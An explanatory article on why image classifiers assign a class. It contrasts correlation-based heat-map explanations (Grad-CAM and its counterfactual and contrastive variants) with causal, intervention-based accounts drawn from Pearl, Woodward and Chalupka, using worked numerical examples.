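# Observed correlation and causal explanation in the question "why this class?" for image classifiers

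## What an image classifier outputs and what a "why" question can ask of it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "car" or "spoonbill". Almost all classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants a computer has adjusted using example pictures. When a network labels a photograph "spoonbill", we can't look up the rule it used, because nobody wrote one. Many researchers have tried to answer the question "why this class?" by other means. The question has two meanings, and telling them apart requires knowing what a classifier computes and a little of the vocabulary statisticians use for causes.

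### From pixels to a prediction

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, small squares of a single colour. The computer stores each pixel as one number or, for colour pictures, as three (red, green and blue). *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford course lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the usual encoding, in which these are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and a colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels is a block of 1,440,000 of them.

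A classifier turns an image's pixel values into one score per class. Li and colleagues show the simplest case, with three classes and a picture of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Each class has one weight for each pixel and a constant called the bias. To score a class, the program multiplies each pixel value by its weight, then adds the four products and the bias.

| Class | Weights for the four pixels | Bias | Score |
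| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0.0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

(The lecture slide shows 61.95 for the ship, which is the sum before the bias is added.) The dog score is the highest, so this toy classifier outputs "dog". A neural network chains many such steps, with simple non-linear operations in between, and ends with the same kind of list of scores. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) writes this as ŷ = f(x), where the network f turns an input x into N scores, one per class. The prediction P is the class with the highest score, P = arg max ŷ.

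The weights come from training. People collect pictures and label each one with a class, independently of what the network outputs. For each training picture, the program compares the scores with the label, computes a penalty (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In an example from Li and colleagues, a picture labeled "cat" scores 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classes stay in the same order. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, −ln 0.13 = 2.04, and would be zero if that probability were 1. The network predicts "car", which is wrong, but the question "why car?" still has an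 answer.

Most of the research on this question uses ImageNet, which grew to over 14 million hand-annotated images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Its yearly competition began in 2010 and used 1,000 of those categories. Many classifiers still choose from 1,000 classes. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compares eight designs dating from 2012 to 2022, all of which end in a softmax over 1,000 classes. An everyday word can cover several of the ImageNet classes, so *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), which evaluates 40 ImageNet classifiers, scores an everyday object by the total probability of all the classes that belong to it.

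Accuracy figures compare predictions with labels. Top-1 accuracy counts a picture as correct when the prediction is the label, while top-5 accuracy only requires the label to be among the five highest-scoring classes. AlRegib and Prabhushankar put human top-5 accuracy on ImageNet at 94.9% and note that networks have passed it. Such figures don't show which properties of the pictures led to the correct predictions. Shukla's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), describes a typical worry. When a network outputs "cow" for a photograph of a cow, the cause may be the shape of the animal's body or the grassland behind it.

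### Features and concepts

A list of pixel values would be an accurate but useless answer to "why cow?" Li and colleagues point out that all the pixels change when the camera moves, although the cow is still a cow. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) also object to pixels, because a single pixel may contribute very little to the output while a pattern across many pixels contributes a lot.

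Explanations therefore usually name features. A feature is any property computable from the pixels, such as a curved neck, a fur colour or a grass background. The weighted sum behind the toy classifier's dog score is also a feature, although there is no ordinary word for it. A concept is a feature that people can name and mark as present or absent in a picture. Sani and colleagues work with concepts, which they call interpretable features. Theirs include "has a curved beak" for birds and, for chest X-rays, effusion (a build-up of fluid), which a radiologist marked on the images.

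Pixels make up the features in an image rather than cause them. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) compares this to the way atoms make up a table. Changing a feature therefore requires changing pixels. Removing the grass from a photograph of a cow, for example, means repainting part of the image and deciding what to put there instead.

### One picture or a whole class

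A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why one photograph was classified as "spoonbill". Writing for the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, describe a network that gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, input as 784 numbers, contains the digit 0. For one such picture, a local method can compute how steeply the score changes as each number changes, and colour the pixels accordingly. The result is a heat map, which marks how much each region of an image counted towards a class, as measured by the method used.

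*Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretability, defines global explanation methods as those that describe a network's average behaviour across a dataset, or across part of one. A researcher who applies such a method only to pictures the network classifies as "spoonbill" gets an explanation of the whole class. Local and global answers can differ and both be right. For example, grass might raise the cow score on average but make no difference in a close-up where the cow fills the frame. Sani and colleagues similarly distinguish links among particular events from links among kinds of event, and choose to explain links among kinds.

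Both sorts of explanation are usually post hoc, meaning they come after the network has finished training. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Berkouk and colleagues use "post hoc" more narrowly than most, applying it only to methods that search the training pictures for ones that activate the network in a similar way. AlRegib and Prabhushankar reserve the word "observed" for the post hoc case in which the trained network has already made its decision.

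### Seeing a value and setting it

Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y among cases where X has the value x. If X is a picture's background and Y is the network's prediction, then P(Y = cow | X = grass) is the share of pictures with a grass background that the network classifies as "cow". Someone can find this share by sorting pictures without changing any of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. Setting X this way is an intervention, which changes one feature and leaves the others as they were.

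Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a barometer. Its needle predicts the weather very well, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Air pressure affects both the needle and the rain. A common cause like this, which makes two things correlated although neither causes the other, is called a confounder.

Some made-up numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days and high on the other half, and that the needle is right 90% of the time in either case. Rain falls on 70% of low-pressure days and on 10% of high-pressure days, whatever the needle shows. Among the days on which the needle points to "low", nine in ten really have low pressure, so

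P(rain | needle = low) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

When the needle points to "high", the same sum gives 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16. Now someone pushes the needle to "low" every morning. The pressure is still low on only half of the days, so

P(rain | do(needle = low)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

Pushing the needle to "high" gives 0.40 as well.

The causal effect of X on Y is the change in Y caused by setting X to one value rather than another. Sani and colleagues write the average effect as E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y | do(x′)], where E is the mean and x and x′ are the two values. For the needle and the rain, this is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, although the observed difference is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. For a classifier, Y is an output of the network, such as the cow score, and the causal effect of a feature is the change in that output caused by intervening on the feature.

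A causal effect is always an effect on a particular outcome. Chalupka and colleagues add that seeing a barometer reading may well cause a person to pack an umbrella. The same reading therefore affects whether the person packs an umbrella but not whether it rains.

The calculation of 0.40 used no experiment. It is a case of a formula that Pearl (2018) gives in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* for a confounder Z:

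P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The calculation weights the probability of rain at each pressure level by how common that level is on all days, rather than on days with a particular reading. Ordinary weather records can therefore yield a causal effect if they include pressure and nothing else affects both the needle and the rain. Pearl notes that the data cannot test the second condition in this simple set-up, so it has to come from what people already know about barometers. Without such knowledge, no observational dataset, however large, shows what an intervention would do.

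### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions into three kinds by the information needed to answer them. Questions of association are about what observing one thing lets us infer about another. For example, sales records are enough to show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss too. Questions of intervention are about what happens if someone acts. If a shop doubles a price, its old sales records alone do not show what customers will do, since earlier price rises may have happened under different conditions.

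A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened, such as whether aspirin stopped a particular headache. Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. In one of his examples, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, and the question is what he would earn if he had finished. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold. Even a controlled experiment does not answer the counterfactual question, because nobody can give patients the drug and then rerun the past for the same patients without it.

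*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's scheme to research on neural networks, mainly language models. The scheme also applies to the cow photograph. The association question is whether the network calls pictures with grass "cow" more often than pictures without grass. The intervention question is whether the cow score changes when someone adds or removes grass. The counterfactual question is whether the prediction for one photograph that the network has already called "cow" would have been different if the animal had stood on sand.

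Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often have evidence of association and report it in the language of intervention or counterfactuals. A correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with a confounder causing both. An intervention can distinguish the two.

The question "why this class?" can be about observed correlation or about causation. Pearl lists "why" under counterfactuals. AlRegib and Prabhushankar, whose example is a network that recognises a spoonbill, answer "Why P?" with a heat map of the bird's head and body, and call this type of answer an observed correlation. On the observed-correlation reading, the question is which features are associated with P, given that the network predicted P. On the causal reading, it is which features would change the network's output if an intervention changed them.

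## The observed-correlation answer: features that go with the predicted class

The name "observed correlation" comes from the 2022 paper by AlRegib and Prabhushankar. They sort explanations by the question a person asks about a prediction P. An observed correlation answers "Why P?", an observed counterfactual answers "What if not P?", and an observed contrastive explanation answers "Why P, rather than Q?", where Q is another of the network's classes.

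### The bullmastiff and the spoonbill

One of their examples is a photograph of a dog and a cat. VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, predicts "bullmastiff" for it. Each question has a different heat map as its answer.

| Question | Type of answer | What the heat map marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why bullmastiff? | Observed correlation | The dog's face |
| What if the bullmastiff was not in the image? | Observed counterfactual | The cat |
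| Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer? | Observed contrastive | The dog's heavy jowls, and the cat |

The other example is the spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat bill. *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, a short course by Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023), presents it as a story with three questioners. A child who has never heard of spoonbills asks "Why spoonbill?" and learns that the bird has a pink, round body and a straight beak. An ornithologist, who already knows that flamingos are pink and round too, asks "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" The heat map for this question marks the neck, because a spoonbill lacks the flamingo's S-shaped neck. It does not mark the legs, although the two birds' legs also differ, so the ornithologist concludes that the network has not learned that difference. A fox asks "Why spoonbill, rather than fox?", and the map marks the neck, beak,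 body and legs.

### What the definition maximises

AlRegib and Prabhushankar give the scheme a probabilistic definition. Let T be features the network has learned to use. An observed explanation is any function that picks the features with the highest P(T | Y) for some class Y. For "Why P?", Y is the prediction P, so the function maximises P(T | P), where the P outside the brackets means probability. Training uses the reverse conditional, adjusting the network so that P(P | T) is high for the right features.

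The two probabilities can be highest for different features. Suppose a network has classified 1,000 bird photographs, 100 of them as "spoonbill", 100 as "flamingo" and 800 as other birds. The body is pink in 95 of the predicted spoonbills, 95 of the predicted flamingos and 10 of the rest. A spoon-shaped bill tip is visible in 80 of the predicted spoonbills and in no other picture.

| Feature | P(feature \| spoonbill) | P(spoonbill \| feature) |
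| --- | --- | --- |
| Pink body | 95/100 = 0.95 | 95/200 = 0.475 |
| Spoon-shaped bill tip | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/80 = 1.00 |

A method that maximises P(T | P) selects the pink body, while one that maximises P(P | T) selects the bill. Both columns come from sorting unaltered pictures. A value of 1.00 for the bill doesn't show that repainting the bill would change the prediction, because the network might be using something that always accompanies the bill. Measuring the effect of repainting would require P(P | do(T)). A slide in the 2023 course labels P(P | T) the "causal explanation", but it isn't one by Pearl's definitions.

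Taken literally, the definition also favours useless features. Every picture that the network calls "spoonbill" contains some edges, so "contains edges" has P(T | P) = 1 and scores higher than the pink body. AlRegib and Prabhushankar exclude such features by asking for those that "specifically lead to" the class. But "lead to" is a causal phrase, so this requirement selects features mostly by causation rather than by the probability.

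### Why they call the answer a correlation

AlRegib and Prabhushankar grant that "Why P?" is a causal question, but they call the answer a correlation because their techniques identify features after the decision is made, without testing what would happen if those features were different. They add that the features are "not causal factors", since flamingos have the same body shape and colour as the spoonbill.

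The flamingo argument is weaker than it looks. A feature shared by two classes can't explain why the network predicted one rather than the other, but it can still raise both scores. In the toy classifier with four pixels, the first pixel has a weight of 0.2 for cat and 1.5 for dog, so brightening it raises both scores. Pinkness could likewise raise both the spoonbill and flamingo scores, but only an intervention would show whether it does.

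The spoonbill example also changes partway through the paper. In the introduction, the heat map for "Why spoonbill?" marks the body and head. Where the paper applies its definition, the features that suffice for recognition are in the neck and legs. According to the next passage, altering the neck or legs would change the prediction to "flamingo", but altering the body would not. The paper therefore answers the same question with both a feature that goes with the prediction (the body) and features whose change would change it (the neck and legs). AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe the example as a toy, so neither version settles what VGG-16 relies on.

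Their list of existing methods shows that they group methods by the question each one answers, not by the kind of evidence it uses. Of 17 methods, they place 12 under observed correlation, 2 under counterfactual and 3 under contrastive. One of the 12, RISE, hides random parts of a picture many times and records how the network's output changes. They classify RISE as interventionist because it changes the data. An answer to "Why P?" can thus be called "observed correlation" even when it comes from an intervention.

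### What the probability is a probability over

A trained classifier normally gives the same output every time it receives the same picture. For one photograph of a spoonbill, the prediction is fixed and each feature is either present or absent, so P(T | P) is 0 or 1 and there is nothing to maximise. To get other values, a researcher has to choose a set of cases to count over, and AlRegib and Prabhushankar don't specify one.

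One choice is all the pictures in a dataset that the network classifies as "spoonbill", as in the table above. This makes P(T | P) easy to measure, provided someone can mark each feature as present or absent. But the result is a global explanation, while the heat maps in the paper explain single photographs.

Another choice is a set of altered copies of one photograph, with random noise added or random patches hidden. P(T | P) is then the share of copies with feature T among those that the network still classifies as "spoonbill". This answer is local, but it depends on how the researcher makes the copies, and making them is itself an intervention.

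The softmax output gives a number such as 0.9 for "spoonbill" given the whole picture, but not the probability of a pink body given "spoonbill". None of the three heat-map methods that the authors recommend estimates P(T | P) either, so the definition is best read as describing the direction of search, from the prediction back to the features.

### How Grad-CAM answers "Why P?"

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method behind the answer "the dog's face". It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter responds strongly. Filters in later layers respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer because the layers after it discard information about location. In VGG-16, these maps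 are 14 by 14.

Suppose instead that there are two 2-by-2 maps. The first, A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], responds to a dog's face in the top left of the picture. The second, A₂ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]], responds to a cat in the top right. The classifier predicts "bullmastiff". The method has five steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the bullmastiff score (before softmax) for every number in both maps. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. Say the gradients are [[0.8, 0.4], [0.4, 0.4]] for A₁ and [[−1.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.8]] for A₂.
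2. Average the gradients within each map. This gives a weight of 0.5 for A₁ and −1 for A₂.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results: 0.5 × A₁ − 1 × A₂ = [[2, −2], [0, 0]].
4. Replace negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result is [[2, 0], [0, 0]].
5. Enlarge this grid to the size of the picture and colour it in.

The heat map marks the top left, where the dog's face is. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative numbers to keep only the regions that count in favour of the class. Without this step, their maps sometimes marked more than the object in question.

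The value 2 is neither a probability nor an exact measure of how much the dog's face matters. The gradient at the face was 0.8, but the averaging replaced it with 0.5. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network, meaning that it treats a complicated function as if it were a weighted sum. (Since a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, it is debatable whether Grad-CAM is purely observational.)

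Such a map can still lead to a useful discovery. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They retrained the network with more male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. The heat maps suggested that the network was using gender, but the retraining gave much stronger evidence because the researchers changed the training data and measured the outcome.

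### "What if not P?": the same map with the sign reversed

Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed a variant that AlRegib and Prabhushankar call Counterfactual-CAM. It reverses the sign of the gradients and changes nothing else. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, the weighted sum becomes [[−2, 2], [0, 0]], and the map after ReLU is [[0, 2], [0, 0]], which marks the cat.

This variant contains only information that Grad-CAM had already computed. If S is the weighted sum in step 3, the "Why P?" map is the positive part of S and the "What if not P?" map is the negative part with its sign reversed, so no location can appear in both.

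The two papers interpret the variant differently. Selvaraju and colleagues take it to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident in P. The numbers fit this interpretation in the simple case where the bullmastiff score is exactly 0.5 times the sum of A₁ minus the sum of A₂. The score would then be 2 − 2 = 0, and erasing the cat's activation would raise it to 2.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar interpret the marked regions as those the network would have used if the dog had been absent. This doesn't follow from the calculation, which uses only the gradients of the bullmastiff score. A fence might lower that score without raising any other class's score. The map would mark the fence, but the fence wouldn't lead the network to predict any particular class. To find out what the network would predict without the dog, one has to compute all the class scores for a picture without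 the dog. The cat is a plausible guess in their photograph, since ImageNet includes several classes of cat.

### "Why P, rather than Q?": the flamingo's neck

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduces the third method, Contrast-CAM. It follows the steps of Grad-CAM but replaces the score for P with a loss between P and Q. This is the ordinary training loss with Q as the label. For a classifier, it equals −ln p_Q, where p_Q is the softmax probability of Q.

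A little calculus shows why this loss picks out differences. Its gradient at any point in an activation map is the average of the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by their probabilities, minus the gradient of Q's score. When the network is almost certain of P, the average is close to the gradient of P's score, so

gradient of the loss ≈ gradient of P's score − gradient of Q's score.

In a new example, a spoonbill photograph produces two maps. A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] responds to the pink body, and A₂ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] responds to a neck without an S-shaped bend. Their averaged gradients are 0.5 and 0.5 for the spoonbill score, and 0.5 and −0.5 for the flamingo score. Grad-CAM for "spoonbill" gives [[2, 1], [0, 0]], with the body strongest. Contrast-CAM has weights of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, which give [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. Only the neck remains, because the body raises both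 scores equally.

Prabhushankar and colleagues found that the choice of Q often makes little difference. An ImageNet picture has 999 possible contrasts, and for most of them, such as "golf ball" and "minibus", the map of the bullmastiff picture marks the dog's face. With "boxer" as Q, the map marks the snout. Boxer is a close alternative to bullmastiff here. Selvaraju and colleagues, who first used the photograph, treat the dog as a boxer, and their VGG-16 gave that class a probability of 0.40. Prabhushankar and colleagues also set Q equal to P. The map then marks whatever keeps the network from being fully confident in P, which in this picture is the cat.

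The maps can also suggest reasons that people wouldn't think of. For example, a network was trained to recognize 14 classes of traffic sign. When it was shown a sign forbidding a right turn, the map for "rather than stop" marked the bottom left corner, whereas people would have mentioned the missing letters. AlRegib and Prabhushankar suggest that the network checks for a straight edge there, which only the stop sign has. Redrawing that corner would test their suggestion.

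### Why neither variant edits the picture

All three methods run the network on the original photograph and never change its pixels, so none of them produces an image of the scene without the dog, or of a spoonbill with a flamingo's neck. The methods differ only in whether they use gradients of the score for P, of the same score with its sign reversed, or of the loss between P and Q.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar chose this approach because there are too many possible edits to try them all, and it is hard to be sure that an edit has changed only the intended feature. Some pictures also show things that nobody can rearrange. One of their examples is a seismic image of rock layers under the Netherlands, in which a network had to recognise a fault.

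They still describe the variants as limited interventions, writing the counterfactual one as P(do(T) | Y = y) and the contrastive one as P(T | do(Y)), though they say that neither is interventionist in the causal sense. The notation is misleading. In Pearl's notation, do() belongs among the conditions, so P(do(T) | Y = y) has no standard meaning. The do(Y) in the contrastive formula is misleading because computing a loss for "flamingo" changes the question without making the network output "flamingo".

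### Whether the three answers are complete

AlRegib and Prabhushankar also argue that the three types of answer together make a complete explanation, one that accounts for all the network's class probabilities. Their proof covers a network with two classes, P and Q, and starts from

1 = P(P) + P(Q).

Let T_P be the features behind a decision for P and T_Q those behind a decision for Q. The law of total probability splits P(P) into a part with T_P and a part without it:

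P(P) = P(P | T_P) P(T_P) + P(P | not T_P) P(not T_P).

P(Q) splits in the same way. Bayes' theorem then reverses each conditional probability, since P(P | T_P) P(T_P) = P(T_P | P) P(P). The result is

1 = P(T_P | P) P(P) + P(T_Q | Q) P(Q) + P(not T_P | P) P(P) + P(not T_Q | Q) P(Q).

They call the term with T_P the observed correlation, the term with T_Q the contrastive explanation and the two "not" terms the counterfactuals.

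The algebra is correct, but it doesn't justify the word "contrastive". The contrast term, P(T_Q | Q), is the correlation term, P(T_P | P), with one class name exchanged for the other. By their own definition, it answers "Why Q?", and it doesn't compare Q with P. The philosopher David Lewis, whom *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes, held that we ask a contrastive question to learn which features separate the actual causal history from its alternative, so the answer has to mention both.

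AlRegib and Prabhushankar also have a separate definition that involves both classes. It uses the intersection of T_P and T_Q, the set of features that the classes share. For a spoonbill and a flamingo, the intersection includes the pink colour and the round body but leaves out the neck. Contrast-CAM finds the neck because it subtracts one class's gradients from the other's, so it fits the ornithologist's question better than either formula does.

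The equation also holds for any choice of features. Suppose that P(P) = 0.9, P(Q) = 0.1, P(T_P | P) = 0.8 and P(T_Q | Q) = 0.7. The four terms are 0.72, 0.07, 0.18 and 0.03, which add up to 1. If P(T_P | P) and P(T_Q | Q) were 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the terms would be 0.27, 0.02, 0.63 and 0.08, which also add up to 1. We therefore can't use the sum to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. No single choice of T_P can maximise every term either, because P(T_P | P) and P(not T_P | P) add up to 1, so one falls as the other rises.

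The last step replaces the four probabilities with a sum of three heat maps. AlRegib and Prabhushankar offer the seismic image as visual support because the three maps together cover its features, but this is only one image. The three questions are still useful without the proof because each needs a different kind of answer.

### What the authors have said since

Prabhushankar and AlRegib returned to causality in the ninth lecture of their 2023 course, under the heading "The Forbidden Word", and told students that explanations "do not highlight causal features" but only attribute a known prediction to features. They gave two reasons why causal features are hard to find in a neural network.

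The first reason is that disjoint features are not available. Testing whether a bird's neck matters requires changing the neck and holding everything else fixed, but no defined set of pixels is "the neck" in every picture. The second reason is that a neural network is not a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its causes. This reason holds for named parts of a bird, since no equation in the network has a variable called "neck". It is less convincing for pixels and the numbers inside the network, because those do follow equations, and a programmer can overwrite any of them and run the rest of the calculation.

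The group's wording has varied more than its position. In 2020, Prabhushankar and colleagues called answers to "Why P?" "visual causal explanations" for simplicity, but warned that these explanations do not allow causal inference. The group's *Introspective Learning* (2022) calls "Why P?" a correlation question, while its *Stochastic Surprisal* (2023) calls it a causal one. AlRegib and Prabhushankar use the three "observed" names again in a 2024 conference tutorial.

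Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, kept the term "observed correlation" but used the contrastive maps in a new way. They made one for every class with a probability above 0.00001 and computed how much the maps varied at each pixel. In the bullmastiff picture, the maps varied strongly around the snout, which other breeds share. They then measured how much these variable regions overlapped with the "Why P?" map on 500 ImageNet pictures. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the average overlap was 0.39 when the prediction matched the label and 0.52 when it did not. The pattern held for all four explanation methods on five of the six networks, but reversed for two methods on the sixth, a Swin Transformer. A "Why P?" map may therefore deserve less trust when the regions it marks also vary with the choice of Q.

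In the same year, the group made its most direct criticism of the field in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024), which argued that most explanation methods treat correlation as causation. Their own method, SHAPE, hides random parts of a picture 6,000 times and scores each pixel by how much the class probability changes when that pixel is hidden. They compared SHAPE with other methods on two standard tests. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and rates a method higher if the class probability falls quickly. The insertion test adds those pixels first and rates a method higher if the probability rises quickly.

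On the ResNet-101 network, SHAPE scored 0.844 for insertion, where higher is better, against 0.687 for Grad-CAM. For deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.088 against 0.174. Yet most of its maps were scattered blotches that people could not interpret, and some marked regions outside the object. Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that the insertion and deletion tests are unreliable and that causal features cannot come from pixels alone. Their results could also mean that the network's output really does depend on scattered pixels, in which case the maps are accurate about the network but unhelpful to people.

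In a 2025 tutorial, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2025) gave explainability and "intervenability" separate parts of the programme.

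## The causal answer: features whose change would change the outcome

The causal answer to "why this class?" draws on the philosopher James Woodward's general theory of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Sani and colleagues apply this theory to image classifiers, and Chalupka and colleagues define when a feature made of pixels is a cause.

### The flagpole and its shadow

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws and particular circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a well-known counterexample. Suppose a flagpole is 6 metres tall and the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon (tangent 0.75). The shadow is then 6 / 0.75 = 8 metres long. The same relation gives the pole's height from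 the shadow, as 8 × 0.75 = 6 metres. Both derivations are valid, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. Woodward (2022) calls the direction of explanation a long-standing puzzle.

Collecting data on more flagpoles doesn't solve the problem, because association has no direction. If long shadows are more common among tall poles, then tall poles are more common among poles with long shadows. Interventions do have a direction. Replacing the pole with a 9-metre one lengthens the shadow to 12 metres, but shining a lamp on the far half of the shadow shortens it to 4 metres and leaves the 6-metre pole unchanged.

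Association can also pick out irrelevant factors. In an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, John Jones takes birth control pills, and no man who takes them gets pregnant. We can correctly deduce that Jones won't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

### What counts as an intervention

On Woodward's account, an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, it needs a general relationship and the actual values of the variables in it, which together must show how the outcome would differ if those values were different. For the flagpole, the relationship is the formula for the shadow's length, and the actual values are the pole's height and the sun's angle. The pole's colour is not part of the explanation,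 because repainting the pole wouldn't change that length.

According to Sani and colleagues, X helps to explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the probability distribution of Y. Not every intervention has to do so, because a causal relationship can hold over a limited range. For example, repainting a bird's beak might change a network's prediction in a close-up but not in a picture where the beak covers three pixels.

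Not every way of changing X is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an action I to count as an intervention on X when the outcome is Y:

1. I alone determines the value of X, overriding whatever usually determines it.
2. I doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. I doesn't itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
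4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those through which X acts on Y.

A drug trial without a placebo group can break the second condition, because taking any pill may help patients recover even if the drug does nothing. In the barometer example, someone who checks the air pressure and then pushes the needle to match it breaks the third condition, so the needle would still predict rain. For images, the second condition is often the hardest to meet. Erasing the grass behind a cow may leave a smudge, which may itself lower the cow score.

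Critics object that this definition is circular because it defines a cause in causal terms. According to the encyclopedia entry, the theory indeed can't reduce causation to something non-causal. But the four conditions don't require us to know already whether X causes Y, so we can still find out with an experiment that meets them.

### The two bars

Chalupka and colleagues illustrate their theory with black-and-white pictures of bars. A vertical bar is a column of pixels that are all black, and a horizontal bar is a row of pixels that are all black. Two hidden fair coins, H1 and H2, determine the content of each picture. The picture contains a vertical bar if H1 = 1 and a horizontal bar if H2 = 1. An observer then either responds to the picture (T = 1) or doesn't (T = 0). The observer could be a person, an animal, a neuron or a machine. (In the formulas of AlRegib and Prabhushankar, T stood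 for features. Here it stands for the outcome.)

The response depends on the horizontal bar and on the coin H1, but not on the vertical bar. Chalupka and colleagues give no probabilities in their description, so suppose that

P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5 × H1 + 0.3 × h,

where h is 1 if the picture contains a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. H1 is a confounder, like air pressure in the barometer example, and the vertical bar is like the needle.

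| Bars in the picture | P(T = 1) when the coins produce the picture | P(T = 1) when someone paints the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal only | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Vertical only | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The middle column contains the observed probabilities P(T | I = i), where I is the picture. An observational class is a set of pictures for which this probability is the same. There are four such classes here. Each contains many pictures because the bars can be in different places and the other pixels can vary.

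For the right-hand column, someone replaces the picture and leaves the coins as they fell. Chalupka and colleagues call this a manipulation and write it man(I = i). Its result is

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ_H P(T | I = i, H) P(H),

which is the adjustment formula from the barometer example, with the hidden coins as the confounders. If someone paints a picture with only a vertical bar, H1 is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the probability of a response is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. A causal class is a set of pictures for which the probability after manipulation is the same. There are two, one with a horizontal bar and one without.

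We can now compare the bars. Among unaltered pictures, half of those with a vertical bar also have a horizontal one, so the probability of a response is (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75. Without a vertical bar it is (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25. Yet painting in a vertical bar changes nothing, because the coin H1 stays as it was. For the horizontal bar, the observed probabilities are (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65 with the bar and (0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.35 without it, and painting the bar in or out gives the same two numbers. The vertical bar is therefore the stronger correlate, with a difference of 0.50 against 0.30, but only the horizontal bar is a cause. (A network trained to predict T from unaltered pictures would have reason to use both.)

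Chalupka and colleagues rule out other sources of correlation by assuming that the response comes after the picture and that nothing in the picture records the response. The response therefore can't cause anything in the picture.

### Visual cause and spurious correlate

The visual cause C is the variable whose value gives a picture's causal class. In the example, it is the presence of a horizontal bar. Its definition covers all possible pictures, so it differs from the minimal sets of pixels that some methods look for in a single picture.

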